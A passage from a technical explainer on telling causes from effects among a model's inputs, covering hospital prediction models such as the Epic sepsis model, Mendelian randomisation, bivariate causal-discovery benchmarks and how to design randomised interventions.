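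In the three-variable example, there is only one best predictor, and it uses the thermometer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such failures structural, because a model cannot get the best held-out score without the misleading input. They mention a skin cancer diagnosis model that relied on ink that doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the picture did not show, in which case the best predictor for those data had to use the ink.

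In other cases, many models have practically the same held-out score, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. For example, we can give the room-temperature model two copies of the thermometer reading, one from a Celsius display and one from a Fahrenheit display, both converted to the same scale. The model can divide the weight of 0.8 between them in any way and still have an error of 0.2, so no test on the original data can distinguish the resulting models. If the Fahrenheit display then starts showing unrelated values, a model with all the weight on the Celsius display still has an error of 0.2, but the error rises to 0.92 for an even split and 3.08 for a model with all the weight on the Fahrenheit display.

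D'Amour and colleagues found a real case in genetics, where many variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell which affect a trait and which merely accompany those that do. The researchers built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, each using a different selection from the same clusters of correlated variants. The models did about equally well on British people, the group they were trained on, but their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The correlation between the models' rankings in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

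This can happen even when the models use the same inputs. In another test, the team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical (75.9% ± 0.11 percentage points), but their performance on altered images varied much more. This variation helps distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which we would expect identically trained models to go wrong in the same way.

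It also makes small differences between test scores harder to interpret. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of medical imaging classification papers had a more than 5% chance of wrongly claiming that their model outperformed another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between random seeds to that analysis and finds in simulations that researchers need even stronger evidence, because retraining a single model with a new seed can produce a statistically significant difference.

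## Evidence from hospital prediction models

Hospitals provide some of the best-documented cases of models that score well by using effects of the target. When clinicians suspect a disease, they order tests, start treatments and write notes, all of which enter the patient's record. A model trained on these records can learn to predict the disease from the clinicians' response to it. Its predictions may be accurate, but clinicians learn nothing new from them because they already suspect the disease.

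### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. The Epic sepsis model, from the medical records company Epic Systems, is one of the most common tools for this in the United States. The original version, released in 2018, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. One of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they see signs of sepsis, so receiving them predicts sepsis even though they fight the underlying infection.

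Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the model's scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 (4.9%) of them. The researchers dated each case from when the patient met formal criteria for sepsis. They looked for earlier signs that clinicians had begun to act: orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe an illness is). In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one such order before the patient met the criteria.

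The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, also called the AUC). Here it is the probability that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Each patient's score was their highest before the cut-off. The table also shows results at the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
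|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cut-off, flagged patients were about as likely to develop sepsis as patients in general. Press accounts, such as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, often give 53% instead of 0.47. That figure uses only the blood culture order as the cut-off. Of the four orders, the blood culture lowered the AUROC the most when used as the cut-off. Counting only scores from before the fluids order lowered it only from 0.62 to 0.61.

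The model may have done worse before treatment simply because it had less information. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Between the second and third cut-offs in the table, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's loss of 0.09 shows how much harder early prediction is, the Epic model's use of clinicians' actions could explain only about 0.06 of its loss of 0.15.

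Taking the highest score also favours whichever group has more scores. The median stay was 268 hours with sepsis and 86 hours without it, so the sepsis patients had more chances of a high score over the whole stay. But the median sepsis patient met the criteria after only 5 hours, so they had far fewer chances before then. If the model produced random numbers, the AUROC for patients with these typical times would be about 268 / (268 + 86) = 0.76 over the whole stay and 5 / (5 + 86) = 0.05 before the criteria were met. The real distortion is probably much smaller, because a patient's successive scores are not independent. Even so, taking the highest score probably causes some of the fall from 0.87 to 0.62, and an AUROC of 0.47 does not necessarily mean the model was no better than chance. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because the same method applied to both.

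### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. On the same visits, the original version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for predictions made before patients met the criteria. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

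The new version therefore seems to rank patients fairly well before clinicians act, but it still raises many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

These results are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones, partly because Wong and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which counts a patient as a case only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis therefore counts as not having it. This makes the label partly an effect of clinicians' suspicions, and a model can score well by predicting what they will suspect. Clinicians also saw the new version's alerts during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made a patient a case. But the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this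 effect was small.

Clinicians did not see the scores in a test at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied the Michigan cut-offs to the new version there. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. But they had dated Sepsis-3 cases from the culture or antibiotics in the first place, so this cut-off could hardly have changed the result. Lactate is not part of that date, and counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. (This figure is hard to interpret, because a measure of precision rose at the same time, perhaps because the cut-off changed the mix of patients.)

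The results for the new version were more encouraging under another definition in the same study, which dates sepsis from abnormal vital signs and organ problems. The AUROC was 0.94, and it fell only slightly when the researchers removed scores produced after the culture and antibiotic orders.

The scoring method matters for the new version too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it without local adaptation at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay, but averaged only 0.62 when they tested, for each hour of the stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to get a high score, which raised the first figure. Scoring individual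 predictions gave higher AUROCs in the other two studies, at 0.75 to 0.86 over the next four or twelve hours in one and 0.84 over the next eight hours in the other.

### Diagnostic codes

Hospitals also record each patient's diagnoses as standard codes, mainly for billing. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction papers based on MIMIC, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the patient's current hospital stay, and 37 of those 92 used diagnostic codes from that stay as inputs.

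To see how much the codes reveal, the researchers trained three types of model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone. The data covered 422,534 admissions, 2% of which ended in death. On held-out data, the AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of some published models that used many other inputs from the same records. The most informative codes included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care.

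Doctors could not have used these predictions, because the hospital finalises the codes after discharge. Trained staff assign them from the signed notes on the whole stay. Ramadan and colleagues imagine a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, the doctors know only about the pain, but the final codes also include the appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest.

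The finished list of codes is a backward input because the outcome affects what the coders write, and not the reverse. Deleting "brain death" from a file would not change whether the patient died. Some individual codes are better described as confounded inputs. For example, a cardiac arrest can cause both the patient's death and the code for cardiac arrest.

Some of the codes don't leak the outcome, because doctors usually know about conditions such as diabetes or a broken leg when a patient arrives. The study did not measure how well these codes alone predict death, so the AUROC of 0.97 for the whole list does not show how much of the accuracy comes from information learned later. The review also did not estimate how much the codes had inflated the results of the 37 papers.

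### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on later X-rays. Because the drain is an effect of the collapsed lung, a model that detects drains can identify many collapsed lungs that doctors have already found, but it is less useful for patients who still need a diagnosis.

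*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) first reported this problem in a public collection of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) quotes those figures and repeats the test with models trained on CheXpert, another public collection. The table gives the AUROCs.

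| Test | All images | Collapsed lungs with a drain | Collapsed lungs without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, NIH images | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert images | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, NIH images | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

In the repeat tests, no image without a collapsed lung contained a drain, so a model could have scored perfectly in the "with a drain" column just by recognising drains. Training on 24,000 images instead of 4,000 improved the results both with and without drains, but on CheXpert it only narrowed the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.08. The gap alone does not prove that the models used the drains, because collapsed lungs with drains may also be easier to recognise for other reasons.

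*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap for a newer model that had learned from both X-rays and medical text. A simple classifier trained on top of that model and tested on the NIH images had an AUROC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. But here the images with drains included thousands with no collapsed lung. Because every image in that group had a drain, drains could not help the classifier tell which ones showed a collapsed lung, so the small gap does not show that the newer model ignores drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. When the researchers inspected five images, they found that three labelled as having no drain did contain one.

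Training can reduce the problem. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes an algorithm trained on images in which the edge of the collapsed lung was marked. Its AUROC was 0.877, compared with at most 0.778 for established algorithms trained on public images without such marks. Drains also influenced its results less. The new algorithm also differed in its design and training images, so the marks may not explain all of the improvement.

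### Asthma and pneumonia

Hospital models can also mislead without using a backward input. Caruana and colleagues describe a well-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. One of their models learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

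Suppose that, with ordinary care, pneumonia kills 15% of patients with asthma and 10% of the others, and that intensive care cuts the risk by two-thirds. If all the patients with asthma get intensive care and nobody else does, 5% of them die, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. But if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the patients with asthma, whose risk without intensive care is 15%.

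Asthma is a cause of the outcome here, not an effect, and it changes the risk of death from pneumonia in two ways. It makes the illness more dangerous, and it leads doctors to give more intensive care. The mistake is using a prediction of risk under the usual treatment to choose a different treatment. For that decision, the hospital needs to know the risk if it gave patients with asthma ordinary care, written do(ordinary care). It cannot estimate that risk without further assumptions from records in which every patient with asthma received intensive care.

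### Checking the dates

The sepsis scores, diagnostic codes and chest drains all suggest the same practical check, which is to date every input and rescore the model using only what existed before anyone acted on a suspicion. It has four steps:

1. Decide when the model is supposed to make its prediction.
2. Find out when each input became available in the record.
3. Find the first sign that someone suspected the outcome, such as a test order or a treatment.
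4. Remove everything later than either the prediction time or that first sign, and score the model again.

The second step is hard because a date in a medical record may be when the event happened rather than when someone recorded it. Some US records flag diagnoses as "present on admission", but hospital staff add the flag only after assigning the diagnosis codes. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using the time at which the system stored each entry. For X-rays, developers need to check more than the date, because the image may show an earlier treatment. They need to leave out images taken after a doctor inserted a drain.

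The drop in the score shows how much the model depends on late information, but some of the drop may come from having less information of any kind. A comparison model without clinicians' orders, like the one in the Michigan study, helps separate these two causes.

A good average score can hide the cases in which a model fails. A model meant to warn clinicians before they suspect anything must always work without information from their later actions, so its average score over the whole hospital stay is the wrong measure.

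Many published models have no defined prediction time. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies that used AI to detect or predict kidney disease. Only 46 clearly predicted a later outcome from information available beforehand, while 122 identified disease that was already present. Detecting existing disease can be useful, but a high score on that task is not evidence that a model can give an early warning.

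### What the check misses

The first order in the record only roughly marks when suspicion began. A worried nurse might measure a patient's temperature more often, or write a longer note, before a doctor orders anything. If the model uses the number of measurements or the text of the notes, its predictions can still reflect the nurse's concern, even when the cut-off removes every order.

The check also does not show the direction of causation. A fever that appears before anyone suspects sepsis may be an effect of the infection, but it correctly passes the check, as does a cough that appears before a pneumonia diagnosis.

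Confounded inputs can also pass the check. In one part of the X-ray study by Pedersen and colleagues, the images came from two makes of machine. One make took 78 of the 82 test images with a collapsed lung, but only about half of the others, so a model could use traces of the machine to predict the disease. The machine does not cause collapsed lungs, and the link could disappear at another hospital. But the input can pass because the machine is chosen before the image is taken, and may be chosen before anyone suspects a collapsed lung. Asthma also passes, since patients have it before they catch pneumonia, so the check does not reveal the effect of treatment.

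Restricting a model to early information does not correct errors in the label. If patients count as having sepsis only when clinicians treat them for it, the model is still partly learning to predict treatment. Doctors could estimate how many cases this definition misses by reviewing a sample of records, including those of untreated patients.

A model that scores poorly once the cut-off is applied may have learned to rely on later information and given too little weight to earlier signs, so its score does not show that early prediction is impossible. To find out how much the early information can predict, developers need to train a new model on that information alone.

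## What can be learned about direction without an experiment

Patterns in the data sometimes show which way causation runs, but only with extra assumptions. Knowing when each input was recorded does not show this.

Suppose we have a long record of just two variables from the three-variable example, the room temperature Y and the thermometer reading Z. In truth, Z = Y + noise of variance 0.25. But the model

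Y = 0.889Z + noise of variance 0.222,

in which the thermometer heats the room, produces exactly the same data. Mooij and colleagues give the general formulas for reversing a model in this way. Both models give Y a variance of 2, Z a variance of 2.25 and the pair a covariance of 2. For two Gaussian variables with mean zero, these three numbers determine the whole distribution, so more data would only make our estimates of them more precise. The models disagree only about interventions. If someone warms the thermometer with a thumb until it shows 3, the average room temperature stays at 0 in the true model but rises to 2.67 in the reverse one.

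To choose between the two causal directions without intervening, we need data from a second environment, a third variable, or an assumption about how causes produce their effects.

### Indistinguishable graphs

Two graphs are indistinguishable, or Markov equivalent, if they imply the same independences between variables. These include conditional independences, where two variables are unrelated among cases that have the same value of a third. The graphs Y → Z and Z → Y imply no independences at all, so they are equivalent. Three variables give us more to compare:

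| Graph | Are X and Z correlated? | Are they correlated among cases with the same Y? |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Yes | No |
| X ← Y ← Z | Yes | No |
| X ← Y → Z | Yes | No |
| X → Y ← Z | No | Yes |

The first three graphs are equivalent. The last one differs because Y is a common effect of X and Z, like the failure to start in the mechanic's example. In general, two graphs without loops are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and agree on which variables are common effects of two unconnected ones. A method that uses only independences can therefore narrow the possibilities only to a set of equivalent graphs.

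### What a third variable adds

In the three-variable example, the weather X and the thermometer reading Z have a correlation of 0.67. Among days with the same room temperature Y, their correlation is zero, which excludes the last graph in the table. If we also know that the weather affects the room temperature, X → Y → Z is the only one of the four graphs that remains.

The weather could also affect the room through the thermometer (X → Z → Y). In that case, X and Y would be uncorrelated among days with the same reading. Their correlation on such days is 0.32, so we can exclude this graph too. A hidden common cause of Y and Z does not fit either. If it were their only link, X and Z would be uncorrelated. If Y also affected Z, X and Z would still be correlated among days with the same Y. The only explanation left is that the room temperature causes the reading.

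This argument needs two assumptions. One is faithfulness: influences must not cancel out exactly. Imagine a world in which the weather warms the thermometer, and both of them warm the room:

Z = X + noise of variance 1.25

Y = 0.2X + 0.8Z + noise of variance 0.2

The second equation is the best predictor of the room temperature, read as a causal claim. This model also reproduces the data exactly, but only because its numbers happen to match. If the 0.2X were 0.3X, X and Z would have a correlation of −0.13 among days with the same Y. We would need about 440 days of data for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Near-cancellations are a practical problem, and *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) notes that they are common.

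*Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, an online essay, describes a similar case. From one table of data on rain, sprinklers and pavements, it derives a sensible graph, in which rain wets the pavement, and an absurd one, in which wet pavements cause rain. Both give a 1 in 4 chance of rain, but keeping the pavement dry with a tarpaulin changes that chance only in the absurd graph. One reader comments that describing the data takes eight numbers with the sensible graph and nine with the absurd one, which is a reason to prefer the sensible graph even without an intervention. Another objects that the same table could describe different variables, such as camping and swimming, for which the nine-number graph is the true one. That is possible only if the influences in that graph happen to cancel.

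The other assumption is that X affects Z only through Y. If the sun also shone directly on the thermometer, X and Z would stay correlated among days with the same room temperature, and the pattern we used to infer the direction would disappear.

The method is impractical when effects are weak. As noted in another comment on the essay, the correlation between the two ends of a chain is the product of the correlations along it. In a chain of three variables where each link has a correlation of 0.1, the ends have a correlation of 0.01, which takes nearly 80,000 cases to detect reliably.

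### Genetic studies

Mendelian randomisation applies similar reasoning to genes. People whose blood contains more C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation, have more heart disease. CRP might cause heart disease, diseased arteries might raise CRP, or something else, such as smoking, might cause both.

Some people carry gene variants that raise their CRP throughout life. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, and heart disease does not change which one. If CRP causes heart disease, carriers should have more heart disease than other people. If CRP is only an effect of the disease, or only shares a cause with it, they should not.

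The C Reactive Protein Coronary Heart Disease Genetics Collaboration (2011), in *Association between C reactive protein and coronary heart disease*, tested whether C reactive protein (CRP) causes heart disease, using data on 194,418 people, including 46,557 with the disease. People whose measured CRP was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) had a 33% higher risk of heart disease. When gene variants raised CRP by the same amount, the risk did not change (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). The interval is consistent with a small effect, but not with one as large as the correlation suggests. CRP can therefore help a model to predict heart disease, but lowering CRP would probably do little to prevent it.

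This method compares the disease risk of carriers and non-carriers, which works even if CRP and the disease have a hidden common cause. Such a cause would spoil a check of whether the variants and the disease are independent among people with the same CRP. But the comparison relies heavily on the variant having no other route to the disease. A variant that also raised cholesterol, for example, could make CRP look harmful when it isn't. The comparison can also mislead if a variant is more common in populations that have more heart disease for other reasons.

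The result does not show whether CRP is a backward input or a confounded one. Researchers can investigate this by checking whether variants that raise the risk of heart disease also raise CRP.

### Order in time

Genes are useful here partly because their values are fixed before the target exists. An input fixed that early cannot be a backward input, but it may still be confounded. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because a change in air pressure causes both.

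People's expectations can make an effect seem to come before its cause. Residents board up their windows before a hurricane arrives, so boarded windows predict hurricanes. An approaching storm leads to a forecast, and people board up because of that forecast, not because of the storm's later arrival.

Recorded times can mislead even when every clock is correct. Suppose a thermometer responds to the room within a minute, but the room temperature is recorded by a sensor that takes ten. Each change then appears first in the thermometer's readings, even though they are the effect. Diagnosis dates can mislead in the same way.

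Social scientists often survey the same people several times and test whether one variable predicts later changes in another. *Testing of Reverse Causality Using Semi-Supervised Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that the models used for this can fail when the time between surveys does not match the time an effect takes. The paper also reports simulated surveys in which X affected Y but not the reverse, and both were measured with error. Larger samples made false findings more likely. When X's effect on Y was strongest, a widely used model wrongly indicated that Y affected X in 19% of simulations with 100 people and 88% with 1,000.

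### The shape of the data

The reverse model of the room and the thermometer works because everything in the example is linear and Gaussian. Other distributions can reveal the direction. Suppose instead that the room temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the thermometer's error anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. At any room temperature, the possible readings cover a range of width 1, but the range of possible room temperatures depends on the reading. A reading of 0.5 is compatible with any room temperature from 0 to 1, while a reading of 1.25 is compatible only with temperatures from 0.75 to 1. The data therefore do not fit any model in which the room temperature equals some function of the reading plus independent noise.

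Additive-noise methods look for this kind of asymmetry. They assume that the effect equals some function of the cause, plus noise that is independent of the cause. Mooij and colleagues describe the general procedure:

1. Fit one curve that predicts Z from Y and another that predicts Y from Z.
2. Calculate the errors of each curve.
3. Measure how strongly each curve's errors depend on its input.
4. Choose the direction with the weaker dependence.

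A curved relationship usually reveals the causal direction, even if the cause and the noise are Gaussian. The best-known case where the direction can't be identified is a straight line with Gaussian noise. Mooij and colleagues call the underlying principle an empirical assumption, because data can fit the wrong direction by coincidence. Their procedure also assumes no hidden common cause, feedback or selection, so it can't be used to check whether an input is confounded.

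Other methods compare the size of the errors. Blöbaum, Washio and Shimizu (2016) argue in *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* that predicting an effect from its cause generally gives a smaller error than the reverse, assuming that the noise is additive and that the cause's distribution carries no information about how the cause produces the effect. Their theorem compares the true causal function with its inverse, rather than the best predictors in each direction. For the room and the thermometer, the best predictor leaves 11% of the variance unexplained in both directions, so comparing those errors would not show which is the cause.

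A third group of methods chooses the direction that allows the shortest description of the data, on the assumption that describing a cause and then how it produces its effect is simpler than the reverse.

### Accuracy on real data

Researchers usually test these methods on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. The labels for which variable is the cause come from expert knowledge. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) notes that this is the only widely accepted collection of real data for this problem.

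Guessing would be right half the time. In Mooij and colleagues' original tests on 100 pairs, an additive-noise method that was among the best overall was 63% accurate, give or take 10 points. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) compared 21 methods and found accuracies from 45.5% to 73.3%. Additive noise scored 60.4%. The table compares five methods from that study on the real pairs and on artificial pairs with additive noise. RDMDL is the paper's own method.

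| Method | Real pairs | Artificial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | 73.3% | 18.0% |
| RDMDL | 71.9% | 49.0% |
| bQCD | 69.6% | 100.0% |
| GPI | 68.7% | 85.5% |
| LCUBE | 58.9% | 100.0% |

LCUBE is always right on artificial data that suit it, but not much better than guessing on real data. SLOPE has the highest accuracy on the real pairs, but is right on only 18% of the artificial ones. Someone with a new pair of variables usually doesn't know which of these two kinds of data it resembles.

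A newer approach trains a neural network on many artificial datasets whose causal graphs are known. The *FoundCause* network gave the right direction for 76.5% of 102 real pairs of variables, more than any of the 11 methods Blöbaum and colleagues compared it with. But some pairs come from the same source, so they are not independent tests. Giving such pairs less weight lowered the network's accuracy to 68.4%, slightly below that of two older methods.

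Published accuracies can be too high. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026), a preliminary paper, reports that SLOPE's published accuracy of 82.4% left out pairs on which the method had given no answer. When SLOPE had to answer every time, its accuracy was 77.2%. Stienstra's own method, which uses ordinary file compression, was right 74.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 85%). There were too few pairs for differences of a few points between methods to mean much. The compression method was right only 42% of the time when one of the variables had between 15 and 50 distinct values, which was the case for a third of the pairs. It was also no better than guessing when there were about 30 data points per pair.

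Some methods can leave the direction undecided. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) tests one that does so if both directions fit the data, which tends to happen when the relationship is close to a straight line. When the researchers made it choose a direction for all 98 pairs they used, two versions were right 54.1% and 66.3% of the time.

None of these figures show how well the methods recognise confounded inputs, because one variable causes the other in every pair. Blöbaum and colleagues tested this separately by hiding 15% of the variables in 14 larger datasets. They then asked three methods, including their own, to find the pairs of remaining variables that had a hidden common cause. The best F1 score was only 0.087. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are true; 1 is perfect.)

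### Unlabelled inputs

Another proposed sign of causal direction is whether semi-supervised learning improves predictions. This method trains a model on labelled examples, which include the target, and unlabelled ones, which contain only the inputs and are often more numerous. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the unlabelled examples help only if some inputs are effects of the target or share a cause with it.

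Their argument assumes that how a cause produces its effect is independent of how often each value of the cause occurs. If the inputs are causes, unlabelled examples show only how often each value occurs, which gives no information about how the inputs affect the target. If the inputs are effects, their distribution partly depends on the target. For example, suppose a disease raises a blood marker by a fixed amount. The marker's values then form two humps, one for healthy people and one for patients, and the distance between the humps is the size of the effect. A few labelled examples are enough to tell which hump is which.

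This doesn't work for the thermometer. Its readings form a single bell curve with a variance of 2.25. The room could contribute 2 and the thermometer's error 0.25, or the room 1 and the error 1.25, and we can't tell which from the readings alone.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked their hypothesis against other researchers' published results. In one group of regression problems, unlabelled examples reduced the error in all seven datasets where they judged the target to be a cause of some inputs (p = 0.0156). They found no clear improvement in the nine datasets where they judged the inputs to be causes of the target (p = 0.65). They classified the datasets before the analysis, but relied on their own judgement to do so. Nine datasets are also too few to show that unlabelled examples never help when the inputs are causes.

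Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a test of whether Y affects X. It needs at least three surveys of the same people, and works as follows when there are exactly three:

1. Choose three people at random, and train a model to predict their first value of Y from their later values of X.
2. Use the model to estimate Y for the other people, add the more certain estimates to the training data, and train the model again. Repeat this until there are no more estimates to add.
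3. Check whether the final model predicts Y better than the first one did.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. If the final model is better in significantly more than half of the repetitions, conclude that Y affects X.

In simulations with a moderate effect of Y on X and no effect in the other direction, the test detected the effect 44% of the time with 100 people, 77% with 250 and more than 99% with 500. When Y had no effect on X, the test gave a false alarm in at most 7.3% of the simulations.

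The team also applied the test to data on 7,748 people from a Swiss survey, to find out whether conflict between work and family life affects job satisfaction or the reverse. The extra training improved predictions of conflict from satisfaction in 5,743 of 10,000 repetitions, but predictions of satisfaction from conflict in only 5,006. Zhang and colleagues conclude that conflict affects satisfaction, not the reverse.

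That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The significance test treats the repetitions as independent even though they all use the same people, so adding repetitions can make a small imbalance look significant without any new data. The simulations also used only linear relationships. If Schölkopf and colleagues are right, unlabelled inputs can also help when they share a cause with the target, so a positive result does not distinguish a backward input from a confounded one.

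### Language models as judges of direction

A language model can infer causal direction from the names of the variables, without any data. It may, for example, identify altitude as a cause of temperature. Most recent tests evaluate models on whole causal graphs, not on the direction of single pairs.

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a method had an F1 score of 0.93 on Asia, a well-known graph of lung diseases and their causes. On a graph of similar size about Alzheimer's disease, published after the model's training data ended, the score was only 0.54. Memory probably explains part of the gap. Given only the Asia graph's name and a list of its variables, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow, but it scored zero on the same test with the Alzheimer's graph. The Alzheimer's graph is also less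 certain to be correct, because it comes from five experts who often disagreed. Combining the language model's graph with a statistical method that used data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

Models newer than GPT-4 may do better on unfamiliar graphs, but memorisation can still distort the tests. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano also reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly, though it had memorised little or nothing of four other graphs. *DMCD* (2026) describes checks for memorisation whose results suggest that the model was working out possible causes from the variables' names and descriptions, not just reciting published graphs.

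A model's answers may also understate what it has learned. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found that researchers could read the causal direction from the internal state of the language model Qwen-14B even when its yes-or-no answers did not express it. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the probabilities of events in two sequences, then infers the direction from those estimates instead of asking the model for it. The method worked significantly better than traditional ones when only one pair of sequences was available.

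For someone checking a model's inputs, it often doesn't matter whether a language model has memorised a causal relationship or infers it. The bigger problem is that a column's name may not reveal how its values arose. In the 2008 pneumonia contest, blank diagnosis fields predicted the disease because the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes. A language model given only the column names could not detect this.

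## How to design an intervention that settles the direction

Names and correlations may leave the causal direction open, but anyone who can change the input in the world can test it. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Choose the suspect input, Z, and two values to set it to.
2. Assign each case to one of the two values by chance, for example with a coin toss.
3. Set Z to the assigned value and leave everything else alone.
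4. Compare the average of the target, Y, in the two groups.

To test whether the thermometer heats the room, we could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to hold the thermometer's reading at 3 or 0, using a tiny heating and cooling element on the bulb. We would need a second thermometer to measure the room's temperature, because the first would no longer respond to it.

We choose the value at random because any other method may depend on something that affects the target. Suppose we chose 3 on days when the weather was warmer than average and 0 on the other days. The room would then be 1.6 warmer on average on the days we chose 3, even though the thermometer had no effect on it. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) traces the remedy to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who pointed out in the 1930s that randomising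 a variable removes the influence of all its other causes.

An intervention can miss an indirect effect if it holds other variables fixed instead of leaving them alone. If we changed the weather but kept the room temperature constant, the thermometer would not respond, and we would miss that the weather affects it through the room. Holding other variables fixed is useful for testing whether an effect is direct. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 experimental data from 15 simulated systems and asked it for the direct causes of an outcome. The model found exactly the right causes in 14 systems when the experiments had held the other candidates fixed, but in only 9 when they had not.

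Setting a variable in the world also differs from editing a model's input. Typing in a reading of Z that is 3 higher raises the output of the model 0.2X + 0.8Z by 2.4, whether Z is a cause or an effect of what the model predicts.

### What each result means

The table shows how two correlated variables respond to an intervention under four causal structures. The responses for selection apply when the intervention happens after the cases have entered the data.

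| Structure | Does Y change when we set Z? | Does Z change when we set Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Z causes Y | Yes | No |
| Y causes Z (backward input) | No | Yes |
| Common cause (confounded input) | No | No |
| Selection on a common effect | No | No |

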